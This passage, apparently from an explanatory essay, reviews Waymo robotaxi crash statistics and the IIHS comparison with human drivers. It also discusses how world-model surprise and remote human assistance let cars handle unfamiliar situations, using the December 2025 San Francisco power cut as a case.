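The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96 percent rarer than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent rarer. The figures count every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

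These are Waymo's own calculations, but an independent study points the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles and counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The same article reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was 4 percent higher, on a small sample.

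Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. The RAND method would require 252 million miles of driving without a death. Waymo has passed that mileage, but its record includes one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was struck by another vehicle, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, because the average mostly reflects ordinary miles. Analysts have objected that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Phil Koopman told reporters that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin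 conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). It is also unclear from the record whether data or world models made the cars safer, since Waymo uses both, along with maps, expensive sensors and human staff.

### Stopping and asking for help

A car can avoid a crash in a situation it can't handle if it detects that the situation is unfamiliar, stops somewhere safe and requests instructions from a person. This reduces the need for coverage, because the car doesn't need the right response to every situation.

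A learned world model can help with the recognition even when its predictions are wrong. The car compares what its sensors report with what the model expected and computes the surprise,

$$-\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

which is large when the model gave the actual observation a low probability. A high value suggests that the car has left familiar conditions. The signal is imperfect, since a burst of confetti is surprising and harmless, while a flooded road may look so much like a wet one that nothing surprising happens until the car is in the water.

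False alarms are a serious problem because unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99 percent of those but also flags one in 1,000 ordinary ones. In a million situations, it will catch 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten requests for help will be unnecessary. A less sensitive detector would interrupt staff less often but miss more floods.

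The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed another weakness. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that they may go, and that so many requests came at once that the answers were delayed. The cars recognised the situation and had a suitable rule for it, but Waymo had assumed that they would need help at different times.

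A rough calculation shows how quickly that can happen. If each of 4,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes two minutes, about 13 people are busy at any moment. If a power cut leads 1,000 of those cars to ask every ten minutes, the company needs 200 people. Floods, storms and new road layouts also affect many cars at once, so a fallback that handles isolated surprises well may be overwhelmed by the ones that matter most to a city. Such a failure barely shows up in crash statistics, because a car stopped at a junction seldom injures anyone, although it may delay an ambulance.

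The cars on the flooded streets failed in the opposite way, by continuing when they should have stopped. But on some roads stopping is also dangerous. A car that stops in a freeway lane to wait for advice may be hit from behind at high speed, so a car on a freeway needs to handle more situations without help than one on a quiet street. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.
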